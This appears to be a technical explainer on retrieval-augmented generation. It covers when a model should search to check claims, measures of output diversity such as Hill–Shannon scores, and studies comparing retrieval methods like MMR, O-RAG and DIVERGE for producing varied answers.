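The gap between the last two columns exaggerates how much a model could gain by deciding better when to search, because answers vary and picking the better of two raises the score even if search has no effect. The test also scored refusals as 0, so it didn't reward a model for abstaining when it lacked the information to answer.

Whether searching helps depends on the question and the model. On short factual questions, requiring the model to search raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 38% to 76% but lowered GPT-5.5's from 65% to 57%.

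Models are poor at predicting when a search will help. In a version of the test that used Perplexity's search engine, GPT-OSS-120B chose to search in 144 cases, and the search helped in 79 of them. The model did not search in another 94 cases where searching would have helped.

Wu and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model needed help. When searches were limited to at most 40% of the subjects, using the classifier to choose which ones to search raised scores by two to five points for five open models, but not for GPT-OSS-120B. The comparison favours the classifier somewhat, because it could rank all the cases first, while the models used up their searches in the order the questions came. Predicting whether a search would help was harder, since that also depends on what the search returns.

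Searching can also make a model answer when it should abstain. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from about 55% to 69%, but lowered correct abstention on the others from about 54% to 48%. One small model, Hermes 3 3B, accounted for most of that drop. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, so the danger seems real but modest for most of them.

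### What checking costs

Wu and colleagues give two costs for GPT-5.5's run on the 500 subjects, $0.94 and $5.80, but don't make clear what each covers. The model searched about 160 times, so each search cost between 0.6 and 3.6 cents. Most models exceeded their budget even when the prompt included the price and the number of calls left, so the software running the model should enforce the limit.

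A search is worth its price if

(g − h) × L > c

where g is the chance that it corrects a wrong verdict, h is the chance that it spoils a right one, L is the cost of a wrong verdict, and c is the cost of the search. If g is 10%, h is 3% and c is 3.6 cents, searching pays when a wrong verdict costs more than about 51 cents.

More reasoning effort doesn't always improve accuracy. In the over-searching tests, raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the computation used per correct response, while overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Exact checks can require much less computation. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes software that checks a model's steps as it reasons and prompts a correction when one is wrong. The software raised accuracy by 1.4 to 5.6 points with only 6–7% more text, though it can't check steps that the model writes as ordinary prose.

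### An order of decisions

1. Abstain at once on claims that no available source could settle, such as the two sorting times in the merge sort passage.
2. Use calculation or code wherever it can settle the claim. These checks are usually cheap, and the result doesn't depend on the judge's confidence.
3. Ask the judge for a verdict from memory on the remaining claims. Accept it only if the uncertainty is below a tested threshold and the fact is unlikely to have changed since the model's training.
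4. Search for evidence on the rest, up to a limit that the software enforces. Accept the new verdict only if it meets its own threshold, and require a contradicting quotation for every rejection.
5. Send the unsettled claims to a person, starting with those that would do the most harm if they were false.
6. Have a person confirm each rejection before anyone changes the text, unless tests on similar text show that automatic correction repairs more claims than it spoils.
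7. Label a new random sample of accepted verdicts whenever the judge, the search engine or the kind of text changes. If a sample of 59 contains even one error, it no longer supports a 5% target, and the builder should tighten the thresholds or test a larger new sample.

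## Whether retrieval makes outputs more varied

Retrieved documents can make a model's answers more varied or more alike. Wright and colleagues gave models 200 different prompts on each topic and found that adding web pages raised the variety of claims by about 70%. In *DIVERGE*, Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026) had models answer the same question ten times and found that ordinary RAG usually made the answers more alike.

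Variety is only useful for some tasks. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks by the kind of difference a user would care about. A question with one correct answer needs no variety. A maths problem may have several methods but only one solution, while a request for advice can have many good answers. The experiments below mostly concern open questions and broad topics, where different answers can all be reasonable.

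### Three measures of output diversity

Software can turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The distance between two answers is 1 minus their similarity. If three answers have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the average distance is 0.2.

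Average embedding distance takes little compute to calculate, but it can miss differences that matter. Wright and colleagues give the example of two sentences with a similarity of 0.94, one calling Claude Shannon the father of information theory and the other denying it.

Answers to the same prompt also share a topic and a format, which makes them similar even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between such answers. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, which *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used as its threshold for convergence. A high similarity score therefore doesn't prove that a model keeps repeating one idea.

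Embedding distance still has some value as a measure. In a small study by Jain and colleagues, 11 people judged whether the answers in 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Embedding distance correlated with the majority's judgments at 0.78 overall, but at only 0.43 on questions with one correct answer.

A second measure is the share of non-overlapping claims. Software splits all the answers into claims, discards each claim that is too similar to one it has already kept, and divides the number kept by the original total. If three answers contain the claims A, B, A, C and A, the software keeps three of the five, so the share is 60%. Hu and colleagues treat two claims as the same when their embedding similarity is at least 0.75, so this measure can also count a statement and its denial as the same claim. The share tends to fall as the number of claims grows, because later claims are more likely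 to repeat earlier ones. Comparisons are therefore safest between sets with similar numbers of claims.

Wright and colleagues use Hill–Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species. Software first groups claims that mean the same thing, then calculates

D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is the share of all claims that belongs to a group, and the sum runs over all groups. The result is an effective number of claims. Four equally common claims give a score of 4. If one claim is much more common than the others, the score is lower than the number of different claims.

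This measure belongs to a family called Hill numbers. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) gives the general formula:

D_q = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1 − q))

A larger q gives rare claims less weight. With q = 0, the formula counts the different claims. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but its result approaches Hill–Shannon diversity as q approaches 1.

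| Shares of three claims | q = 0 | q = 1 (Hill–Shannon) | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 3 | 2.83 | 2.67 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 3 | 1.48 | 1.23 |

Many studies report the entropy, −Σ p ln p, without taking the exponential, which makes differences harder to interpret. Going from 8 to 16 equally common claims doubles the Hill–Shannon score but raises the entropy by only a third, from 2.08 to 2.77.

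The three measures can rank the same sets of answers differently:

| Ten answers | Average embedding distance | Non-overlapping claims | Hill–Shannon diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer lists the same 20 claims | Close to 0 | 10% | 20 |
| Every answer makes a single claim that no other answer makes | Higher | 100% | 10 |

A reader who sees only one answer learns more from the long list, but one who wants ten alternatives to choose from needs the ten different claims, even though their Hill–Shannon score is half as high.

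Schaeffer and colleagues found a real case of this in 750 metaphors about time. When they counted what each response compared time to, the effective number of comparisons was 6.23. But 132 responses offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave just one, the effective number was only 1.86, and 85% compared time to a river.

### Why samples must be equally complete

Suppose one model chooses at random from 100 equally likely claims and another from 10,000. A researcher who collects 200 claims from each will find about 87 different claims from the first model and 198 from the second. The second model can produce 100 times as many different claims but appears only 2.3 times as varied, because the samples include most of the first model's possible claims but only about 2% of the second's.

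Taking samples of the same size removes one source of error. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) found that entropy depended on sample length, and that cutting the samples to a common length greatly weakened this dependence. But the two models' samples in the example are already the same size, and the comparison is still badly wrong.

Wright and colleagues compare samples that are equally complete instead. They estimate completeness from how many claims appear only once or twice:

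completeness = 1 − (f₁ / n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

Here n is the number of claims in the sample, f₁ is the number of different claims that appear exactly once, and f₂ is the number that appear exactly twice. If many claims appear only once, there are probably many more still to find. In the broad model's sample, about 196 claims appear once and two appear twice, which gives a completeness of 2%.

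Software then removes claims at random from the more complete samples until they match the least complete one. The narrow model reaches 2% completeness with about two claims, and the broad model has 198. The ratio is now about 99, close to the true 100. A real comparison would need much larger samples, since two claims are too few for a stable result.

### Retrieval with many different prompts

Wright and colleagues tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025, ranging from small open models to GPT-5. They chose 155 topics: 30 general ones, such as democracy, and 125 people and events from 12 countries. For each topic, every model received the same 200 prompts, such as a request for an essay. The models answered each prompt once from memory and once with retrieval, producing 1.7 million responses and 70 million claims.

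For retrieval, the researchers collected the top 20 Google results for each topic. Software selected the paragraphs that best matched each prompt, up to about 1,000 tokens in total. It also shuffled the ranking of the more relevant paragraphs, so different prompts could retrieve different text.

Without retrieval, the average Hill–Shannon score, a measure of diversity, was about 940. Retrieval raised it by about 657 (95% confidence interval roughly 623 to 690). The analysis accounted for differences between models, so the gain doesn't come from using retrieval with models that already gave more varied outputs.

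The choice of model can affect variety more than retrieval does. Wright and colleagues report that GPT-5 produced more than five times as many effective claims as GPT-4o, while retrieval raised the average by a factor of 1.7. Smaller models also produced more varied outputs than larger ones.

Web search results were more varied than any model's outputs. The top 40 results on a topic scored an average of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages was often less complete than the models' samples and the researchers couldn't make it more complete. But the models with retrieval could draw on only 20 pages, so having fewer sources may explain some of their disadvantage.

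Retrieval helped most where the sources were varied. Wright and colleagues averaged the results for each of the 12 countries and for the general topics. Across these 13 groups, the correlation between the diversity of the search results and the gain from retrieval was 0.73. The general topics and those from the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained more than most. The researchers suggest that searching from the US left out material about some other countries.

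With only 13 groups, a correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9. The groups also differ in other ways, such as how much text about them was available to train the models. Still, the result fits the idea that retrieval adds variety by bringing in different content.

None of these scores measures how many of the claims were true. If a model gives a wrong date in one answer and the right date in another, the two dates count as different claims. Small models tend to make more factual errors, so some of their extra variety may consist of mistakes. Retrieval could reduce errors while adding new facts, and the score would then understate its benefit. But it could also add errors from unreliable pages. A builder can only tell these cases apart by checking the claims.

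### Retrieval with one repeated question

Hu and colleagues tested a different use of retrieval, in which someone asks for several answers to the same question. They took 100 questions each from the datasets Infinity-Chat, which contains everyday requests such as which mountains are cheapest to climb, and IssueBench, which covers political and social issues. Four models each gave ten answers to every question.

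In the simplest condition, repeated sampling, the model answered ten times without retrieval. Its answers could still differ because models choose each word partly at random. In ordinary RAG, software searched the web for the question, cut the pages into passages, and gave the model the five that best matched the question.

The paper's main table doesn't show which method produced more varied answers, because its scores combine diversity with quality. For GPT-5.1 on Infinity-Chat, for example, the combined score based on embedding distance is higher for ordinary RAG than for repeated sampling. The appendix reports the diversity scores separately:

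| Questions and model | Embedding distance, repeated sampling | Embedding distance, ordinary RAG | Non-overlapping claims, repeated sampling | Non-overlapping claims, ordinary RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-Chat, GPT-5-mini | 0.100 | 0.106 | 51.0% | 46.7% |
| Infinity-Chat, GPT-5.1 | 0.096 | 0.107 | 47.4% | 46.5% |
| Infinity-Chat, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.139 | 0.089 | 44.8% | 38.3% |
| Infinity-Chat, Qwen3-235B | 0.136 | 0.078 | 31.7% | 33.1% |
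| IssueBench, GPT-5-mini | 0.137 | 0.126 | 45.6% | 39.4% |
| IssueBench, GPT-5.1 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 42.7% | 40.3% |
| IssueBench, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.191 | 0.118 | 48.0% | 34.4% |
| IssueBench, Qwen3-235B | 0.172 | 0.087 | 29.0% | 30.0% |

Ordinary RAG scored lower in 11 of the 16 comparisons and slightly higher in five. The clearest losses were in embedding distance, which fell by 36% to 49% for the two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. It changed by no more than about 11% for the two GPT-5 models, and not always in the same direction.

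The claim scores may overstate how varied the outputs of ordinary RAG are. For GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, output cost an average of $0.044 per question with ordinary RAG, compared with $0.119 for repeated sampling. The answers with retrieval were therefore probably shorter, although providers also charge for reasoning that users don't see. Shorter answers usually contain fewer claims, which leaves fewer chances to repeat one. An equal share of non-overlapping claims could also mean fewer different claims in total.

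Hu and colleagues also tried three common ways to make retrieval more varied. One avoids choosing passages that resemble each other, another shuffles their order, and a third searches with several versions of the question. The table compares each with repeated sampling on the same 16 scores.

| Method | Higher than repeated sampling | Equal | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 5 | 0 | 11 |
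| Avoiding similar passages | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Shuffling the passages | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| Using several queries | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| All three changes | 9 | 0 | 7 |

The paper's conclusion that RAG reduced diversity even with these changes is too strong for the version with all three, which scored higher than repeated sampling slightly more often than lower. But its advantages were small, and the two open models still had much lower embedding distances. Hu and colleagues had a reason to look for weaknesses in these methods because they were presenting their own alternative, but the raw scores support their main point that varied passages don't reliably lead to varied answers.

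Using several queries produced less varied answers than ordinary RAG did in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The queries were all versions of the same question, so the searches may have all returned the most typical passages. Shuffling produced more varied answers than ordinary RAG did in all 16 comparisons, even though it seems to have changed only the order of the text.

### Why the studies may differ

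Neither team tested why its results differ from the other's, so the following explanations are interpretation.

The choice of measure probably explains a good deal. When Wright and colleagues rescored their own responses using average embedding similarity, the effect of retrieval disappeared. Retrieval may have added many specific facts without changing the overall subject or style of the answers, which would raise the number of different claims but hardly affect the embeddings.

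The two studies also counted different kinds of claims. Wright and colleagues counted any factual statement about the topic, so the height of a mountain and the price of a permit would be two claims. Hu and colleagues had their software extract only claims that could answer the question by themselves, and leave out supporting facts. If ten answers recommended Ben Nevis for ten different reasons, they would count one claim repeated ten times. Retrieval may be better at supplying new reasons than new recommendations.

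Wright and colleagues compared models with and without retrieval on the same 200 prompts, so the prompts alone can't explain the gain. But each prompt could retrieve different paragraphs, which gave retrieval more chances to add something new. When Hu and colleagues repeated a question exactly, the search probably found the same passages each time. Those passages may have drawn all ten answers towards the same few points.

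Changing only the wording of a prompt may not vary the outputs much. *Artificial Hivemind* compared responses from 42 models to 30 prompts and four paraphrases of each. The average similarity was 0.821 for responses to the same prompt and 0.781 for responses to different paraphrases. Wright and colleagues asked for different kinds of text in many of their prompts, which probably varied the answers more than paraphrasing would.

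The choice of models may also have affected the results. Wright and colleagues mostly tested models that were smaller or older than the four Hu and colleagues tested. A web page adds more new information when the model has learned little about the topic. But this can't be the whole explanation, because both studies included models from the GPT-5 family.

A builder could separate the effects of the prompts and the passages by testing four conditions on the same questions:

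- the same prompt with the same passages every time
- the same prompt with different passages
- different prompts with the same passages
- different prompts with different passages

Running each set of prompts without retrieval would show how much variety the model produces by itself. The builder should score every condition with the same measures and choose the main measure according to what users need. If users will see several answers side by side, a high Hill–Shannon score isn't enough, because every answer could contain the same long list.

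### Whether the retrieved content matters

Adding documents to a prompt gives the model new information and also changes the text from which it predicts its next words. The second effect might produce some variety even if the documents were useless.

Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, tested this effect without retrieval. They had a language model draft questions that ask for a list, such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors", and removed duplicates and weak questions by hand. They asked a model each of the remaining 100 questions 100 times. In some runs, they placed a random word or sentence before the question. One prompt began with "The sore enigma pauses eyestrain" and then asked for ten fruits high in vitamin C.

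The table shows the results for questions that didn't ask for the largest, most popular or otherwise highest-ranked items. The effective numbers are converted from the average entropies, which appear to be in bits. Because each answer lists ten items, the effective numbers can hardly fall below ten.

| Model | Effective number of items, ordinary prompt | With a random word | With a random sentence |
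|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.4 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| Nova Pro | 17.5 | 19.0 | 18.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.6 | 12.9 | 12.6 |
| Mistral Large | 15.2 | 16.9 | 17.6 |

Adding random text made the lists more varied for all four models, though only slightly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose average entropy rose from 3.65 to 3.66 with the random sentence. Gemma gained the most, with its median number of different items rising from 18 to 35 with a random word. Adding ten words instead of one made no clear difference.

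Meaningless strings such as "askfjiwubrc" also made Gemma's lists more varied, and Agrawal and Goyal report that the increase was statistically significant. But their scores for random strings are identical to those for random words in every column, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

These results suggest that changing the context can add some variety even when the new context contains no relevant information. The experiments by Hu and colleagues support this idea, because shuffling the passages raised every diversity score. A study that compares retrieval only with an unchanged prompt may therefore overestimate how much variety comes from the documents' content.

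But the random-text experiment can't rule out an added benefit from documents, because it had no retrieval condition and covered only short lists of familiar items. Random words also can't supply facts about an actor or a mountain that was missing from the model's training data. Wright and colleagues found that more varied sources were linked to larger gains. This is evidence that content matters too, since a change of context alone should help about equally whatever the sources contain.

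Extra variety was sometimes undesirable. Agrawal and Goyal also used questions such as "Name 10 largest African countries by area", which has only one correct set of answers. If a model already gives those ten countries, any new country is a mistake. They noticed no decline in quality, but they didn't measure accuracy.

A better test would compare the same model's outputs when it is given relevant passages, passages about an unrelated topic, and no passages. The two kinds of passage should be equally long and change equally often. If the unrelated passages produce nearly as much variety as the relevant ones, the builder can skip the search. If the relevant ones produce more, the builder should still check whether the additional claims are true and answer the question.

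Sato (2026), in *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off*, varies answers without changing the prompt by spacing out the random numbers used to choose words. When a model writes three answers at once, separate random draws may all land on the same likely word. Evenly spaced draws make this less likely, while each answer by itself keeps the same probabilities. Sato also rearranges the model's vocabulary so that words with similar meanings are next to each other, which makes the spaced draws more likely to land on different meanings.

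Sato tested four small models on everyday questions with many possible answers. The method covered about two to four percentage points more of the answers people commonly gave than separate random draws did. The method requires control over how the model chooses words, which companies that sell access to their models often don't provide. It also can't supply facts the model doesn't have.

### Pages written by models

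Retrieval can add variety only if the retrieved pages differ from each other and from what the model would have written without them. That becomes less likely as people publish more text from language models. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) ran an AI detector on pages that ChatGPT had cited in answers to their test questions. The detector classed 38.9% of the pages as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. AI detectors make mistakes, so these figures are estimates.

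Druck and Smith then simulated what happens when a model retrieves articles based on its own answers:

1. The model reads a set of web pages and answers a question ten times.
2. It expands one or more of these answers into articles.
3. Software adds the articles to the collection of sources or uses them to replace original pages.
4. The model answers the question ten more times from the new sources, and the process repeats.

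In one example, GPT-5.2 was asked for the best current streamers on the video platform Twitch. At first, some names appeared in all ten answers and others in only one or two. After five rounds, every name appeared either in all ten answers or in none. One streamer had gone from half of the answers to all of them, while another who had often appeared was gone.

The full study used 1,019 questions and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. About 80% of the 1,528 simulations ended with answers that were essentially the same. For questions that compare named things, this meant all ten answers listed the same things. For other questions, it meant the two answers in every pair the researchers compared were paraphrases of each other.

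In the most realistic version, the researchers kept the original pages and had a search tool choose passages from the whole collection. In the largest test of this version, the share of the 742 questions with identical lists rose from 7% to 74%. The answers did not converge this way when the researchers ran the same process without adding the model's articles.

In a version that replaced one page per round with an article by the model, the share of questions with identical lists rose from 3% to 23% after the first replacement. The model cited its own articles 39% of the time, compared with 9% for other AI-written pages and 7% for human-written ones. Its articles answered the question more directly, but this didn't explain the whole difference. Among pages that GPT-5.2 gave top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model cited its own articles 38% of the time and the original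 pages 13% of the time.

AI-written pages in general did not have this effect. About 40% of the original pages in the one-page-per-round test were AI-written, yet few questions started with identical lists. Druck and Smith did not test what happens when people keep adding articles written by other models. Their simulations included no new human writing and assumed that someone publishes the model's answers to the exact question it will receive again. The results show how a model can narrow its own sources, but not how often this already happens on the web.

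Accuracy scores may not show that the sources have become less varied. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) started with ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions and gradually added 20 articles written by a small GPT-5 model. The model wrote each article by combining some of the original pages and adding words that should help it rank well in searches.

| Share of all pages written by the model | Share of the top ten results written by the model | Correct answers |
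|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 69.5% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 67.7% |

These results come from a standard keyword search. When a language model ranked the pages instead, generated articles also made up about 80% of the top ten by the end, and accuracy rose slightly, from 68.4% to 70.2%. Yu and colleagues call this a collapse in source diversity, but they measured who wrote the pages, not how many different claims the pages contained. But the generated articles were rewritten from the same ten pages, so they could add little independent evidence.

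A builder should measure the diversity of the retrieved passages as well as that of the answers. Hill–Shannon diversity works for both if the samples are equally complete. If the passages are varied but the answers are not, the problem is how the model uses the passages. If the passages repeat each other, the builder needs more varied sources.

The builder can keep the model's own answers out of a private collection by logging them and comparing each new document with the log. This is much harder on the open web, where an AI detector may miss edited text. A person can also ask a model for the ten best films and write an article about them in their own words. A detector should not flag that article, because a person wrote it, but the list of films still came from the model.

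## Turning varied documents into varied answers

Since varied passages don't reliably lead to varied answers, a builder can give each answer different evidence:

1. Choose sources with different authors, dates and positions on the question.
2. From the search results, choose passages that are relevant but don't repeat one another.
3. Give each answer its own viewpoint and its own passages.
4. Keep a record of the viewpoints and passages already used, and steer the next answer away from them.

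The choice of sources limits which views the answers can include. For example, the web search that Hu and colleagues used skips social media and PDF files. This removes a lot of noise, but it also removes many research papers and official reports, and later steps can't recover views found only in the skipped sources.

### Choosing passages that don't repeat one another

A search that ranks passages by relevance alone can fill the top places with near-copies. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein proposed in 1998, chooses passages one at a time and lowers the score of any that resemble those already chosen. At each step it takes the passage i with the highest score:

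score(i) = α · r_i − (1 − α) · max cos(i, j)

Here r_i is the relevance of passage i to the question, and the maximum is passage i's highest cosine similarity to any passage j already chosen. The weight α sets how much relevance counts. *Diversity Enhances an LLM's Performance in RAG and Long-Context Task* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that compares each passage only with the most recently chosen ones.

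Suppose that MMR has chosen passage A and has to choose between B and C, with α at 0.5 so that both parts have equal weight:

| Passage | Relevance | Similarity to A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.5 × 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.95 = −0.035 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25 |

MMR chooses C, although B is more relevant, because B adds little to A. B would win only if α were above about 0.81.

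Studies disagree about whether this helps. Wang and colleagues selected a tenth of each document's text in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. MMR raised the share of selections that contained the right answer from 58.6% to 63.2%, and the share of GPT-4's answers that contained it from 51.7% to 57.3%. On TriviaQA, the selections improved by about two points but GPT-4's answers hardly changed, perhaps because it could already answer many of the questions without the documents. The weights they tried included one that ignored similarity altogether, so MMR was unlikely to do worse than relevance alone.

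Salemi, Samarinas and Zamani (2025), in *Plan-and-Refine*, measured how many relevant subtopics an answer covered. Choosing passages with MMR lowered coverage for two of three models and raised it slightly for the third.

### When to avoid repetition and when to rank by relevance

In *Finding the Right Balance*, Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such conflicting results. They measured whether the chosen documents contained the necessary evidence and whether the answers were correct, but not how varied the answers were. MMR helped when the search results contained many near-copies and the question needed several pieces of evidence, but it usually did harm when there were few near-copies.

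One question needed two articles, on the 1925 Birthday Honours and on King George V. The top five results by relevance were the honours lists for 1925, 1915, 1924, 1926 and 1927, so the article on George V was missing. MMR with equal weights removed the repetition but missed that article too. It scores passages higher for being different, whether or not the difference is useful, so it filled the places with articles such as "Edward VII" and "George Champagne".

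Brouillette and colleagues varied the amount of repetition by adding copies of passages with the sentences reordered. The table shows how often Qwen3.8-27B's answers exactly matched the reference on HotpotQA, whose questions each need two documents.

| How software chose the five passages | Few near-copies | Many near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| By relevance alone | 50.8% | 41.7% |
| MMR with α = 0.7 | 47.6% | 47.8% |
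| MMR only when the top passages repeat each other | 50.8% | 47.8% |

With α at 0.5 and few near-copies, MMR did even worse, at 41.6%. The test with many near-copies was deliberately severe, because half of the copies came from passages needed to answer the question. Repetition from cutting documents into overlapping passages, which is common in practice, had a much smaller effect.

The rule in the last row uses the Vendi score, which measures the effective number of distinct passages. It is similar to Hill–Shannon diversity but is calculated from the similarities between passages. By this measure, A and B in the earlier example count as about 1.1 passages, and A and C as about 2.0. The system first chooses passages by relevance, then switches to MMR if their Vendi score is below the number of pieces of evidence the question needs. Brouillette and colleagues took that number from the dataset's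 labels. A real system would have to estimate it, and they didn't test the rule with estimates.

They also state that their conclusions don't extend to open questions, where variety is valuable in itself. A builder who wants varied answers may therefore accept a small loss of relevance that would be a mistake for a factual question. Removing near-copies helps in both cases.

### Opposing opinions in similar words

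Two passages can have similar embeddings and still disagree, such as one saying that Claude Shannon was the father of information theory and another saying that he wasn't. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) points out that MMR would penalize choosing both, even though a reader interested in opinions needs both.

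The O-RAG system labels opinions before anyone searches. A language model finds the topics in each document and records the writer's sentiment, its strength and the emotions the writer expresses. It also records details about the writer, such as the size of a seller's business. Software then makes a separate entry for each topic, so a review that praises a hotel's pool and complains about its restaurant becomes two entries.

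Most of the tests measured the retrieved documents. Agrawal and colleagues compared the mix of sentiment in the top 20 documents with the mix in the whole collection, using Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution has to change to match another. O-RAG reduced the distance by 18% on a forum for online sellers and by 24% to 48% on reviews of three hotels. Much of the gain may have come from splitting documents by topic. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling, splitting without opinion labels gave a wider spread of sentiment than splitting with them, but with Mistral Large, adding the labels widened the spread.

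Five colleagues of the researchers also compared the answers blind, and preferred O-RAG's in 79% of 48 pairs. The comparison covered only the seller forum and didn't test whether readers got an accurate idea of how opinion was divided.

On the seller forum, the retrieved opinions became more varied, but the share of business-size categories represented in the results fell from 78% to 68%. Among documents that mentioned the question's topic, however, representation improved. Ordinary retrieval had apparently reached a wider range of sellers partly by returning off-topic posts.

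O-RAG is designed to represent opinions in proportion to how common they are. If 90% of reviews are positive, a proportional set of ten would contain about nine positive ones. Someone who wants to hear every serious objection needs a different target, such as at least one passage for each position.

### Giving each answer its own viewpoint

DIVERGE, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, handles the last three steps of the procedure together. The first answer comes from ordinary RAG, and a language model lists the viewpoints in it. For each later answer, the system goes through these steps:

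1. The model reads the question and the list of viewpoints so far, and proposes one that is missing.
2. It writes a search query for that viewpoint, and software searches the web.
3. Software ranks the passages, favouring those that are relevant to the query and unlike passages from earlier rounds.
4. The model writes an answer to the original question from the new viewpoint, using the top five passages.
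5. The model revises the answer so that it deals with the original question and follows any explicit instructions in it.
6. Software stores the query, passages, viewpoint and answer for the next round.

For the question about the cheapest mountains to climb, one of the paper's sample answers is written from the viewpoint of someone using gear they already own. It recommends Mount Fuji, Ben Nevis and three other mountains that need only ordinary hiking equipment. For a later answer, the model could start from travel costs or permit fees and search for different pages.

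The ranking in the third step extends MMR with a penalty for repeating earlier rounds:

s(d) = α · Rel(d, q) − β · max Sim(d, h) − P(d)

Rel(d, q) is the relevance of passage d to the current query, and the maximum is d's highest similarity to any passage h from an earlier round. P(d) is a further penalty if d resembles passages already chosen in the current round. Hu and colleagues set α to 0.7 and β to 0.2. Suppose A came from an earlier round and nothing has yet been chosen in this one, so P is zero. B scores 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.426, and C scores 0.7 × 0.70 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.45. C still ranks first, but only slightly ahead of B, so these weights favor relevance much more than equal weights do.

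The prompt for the fifth step includes an instruction to correct inaccurate statements, but otherwise contains only the question, the viewpoint and the draft. Without the retrieved passages, the model has to correct facts from memory, so the step is a weaker check than the instruction suggests.

### DIVERGE compared with asking for several answers

Asking a model directly for ten different answers is much simpler than using retrieval to vary them. Hu and colleagues tested three prompts that do this. The first asks for a list of ten answers in one reply. The second shows the model its previous answers and asks for another, ten times. The third, called verbalized sampling, asks for ten answers in one reply with a probability for each, and tells the model not to pick only the most likely or safest ones.

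The table shows the results on Infinity-Chat, the set of everyday requests. "Distance" is average embedding distance, "claims" is the share of non-overlapping claims, and "quality" is a score out of 5 from a language model judge.

| Method | GPT-5-mini: distance | Claims | Quality | GPT-5.1: distance | Claims | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.100 | 51.0% | 4.58 | 0.096 | 47.4% | 4.59 |
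| One list of ten | 0.446 | 83.9% | 3.42 | 0.309 | 76.6% | 4.06 |
| One answer after another | 0.176 | 66.7% | 4.45 | 0.131 | 58.5% | 4.51 |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.417 | 82.2% | 3.60 | 0.217 | 67.5% | 4.45 |
| Ordinary RAG | 0.106 | 46.7% | 4.44 | 0.107 | 46.5% | 4.45 |
| DIVERGE | 0.269 | 81.8% | 4.34 | 0.219 | 77.0% | 4.46 |

DIVERGE more than doubled the embedding distance for both models, and Hu and colleagues report that it roughly doubled diversity across their four models and two sets of questions. The share of non-overlapping claims in this table rose by about 60%. It started near 50%, so it could hardly have doubled. Shorter answers may also have raised this score.

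Quality fell by about 5% for GPT-5-mini and 3% for GPT-5.1, compared with repeated sampling. Ordinary RAG also lowered quality by about 3% for each model. With GPT-5.1, the viewpoints added variety without lowering measured quality more than ordinary RAG did.

How much DIVERGE improves on a prompt depends on the model. GPT-5-mini's quality dropped sharply when it wrote ten answers in one reply, possibly because each answer was short and poorly explained. GPT-5.1 did much better. With verbalized sampling, it almost matched DIVERGE on embedding distance and quality, and was behind only on claims. For a strong model, verbalized sampling is worth trying first, since it needs a single reply and no search. DIVERGE makes more sense when the answers depend on recent or specialised facts that the model may not have learned.

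Simply adding retrieved documents to the three prompts gave a worse balance of diversity and quality than DIVERGE in every case. Some of these combinations produced more varied answers, but their quality fell clearly.

### What the quality scores measure

The quality judge is text-only, and its prompt contains the question and the answer but not the retrieved pages or a reference. The only criterion about evidence is whether the answer explains its claims reasonably, so an answer with a plausible false claim could get full marks.

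The prompt also tells the judge not to treat a relevant and helpful focus on particular aspects as a weakness. That is sensible for a set of answers with different viewpoints, but it favours DIVERGE, whose answers are narrow by design. A user who reads only one answer may be less satisfied than the score suggests.

Hu and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with people's on 1,500 examples. The judge's κ with the average human rating was 0.54, weighted to count large disagreements more heavily. Individual people reached 0.61 with the same average and 0.44 with each other. Hu and colleagues also removed headings and viewpoint labels from the answers and scored them again, which made no significant difference. These tests make it less likely that DIVERGE's format inflated its scores, but they don't show that the answers are true.

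### Which steps matter

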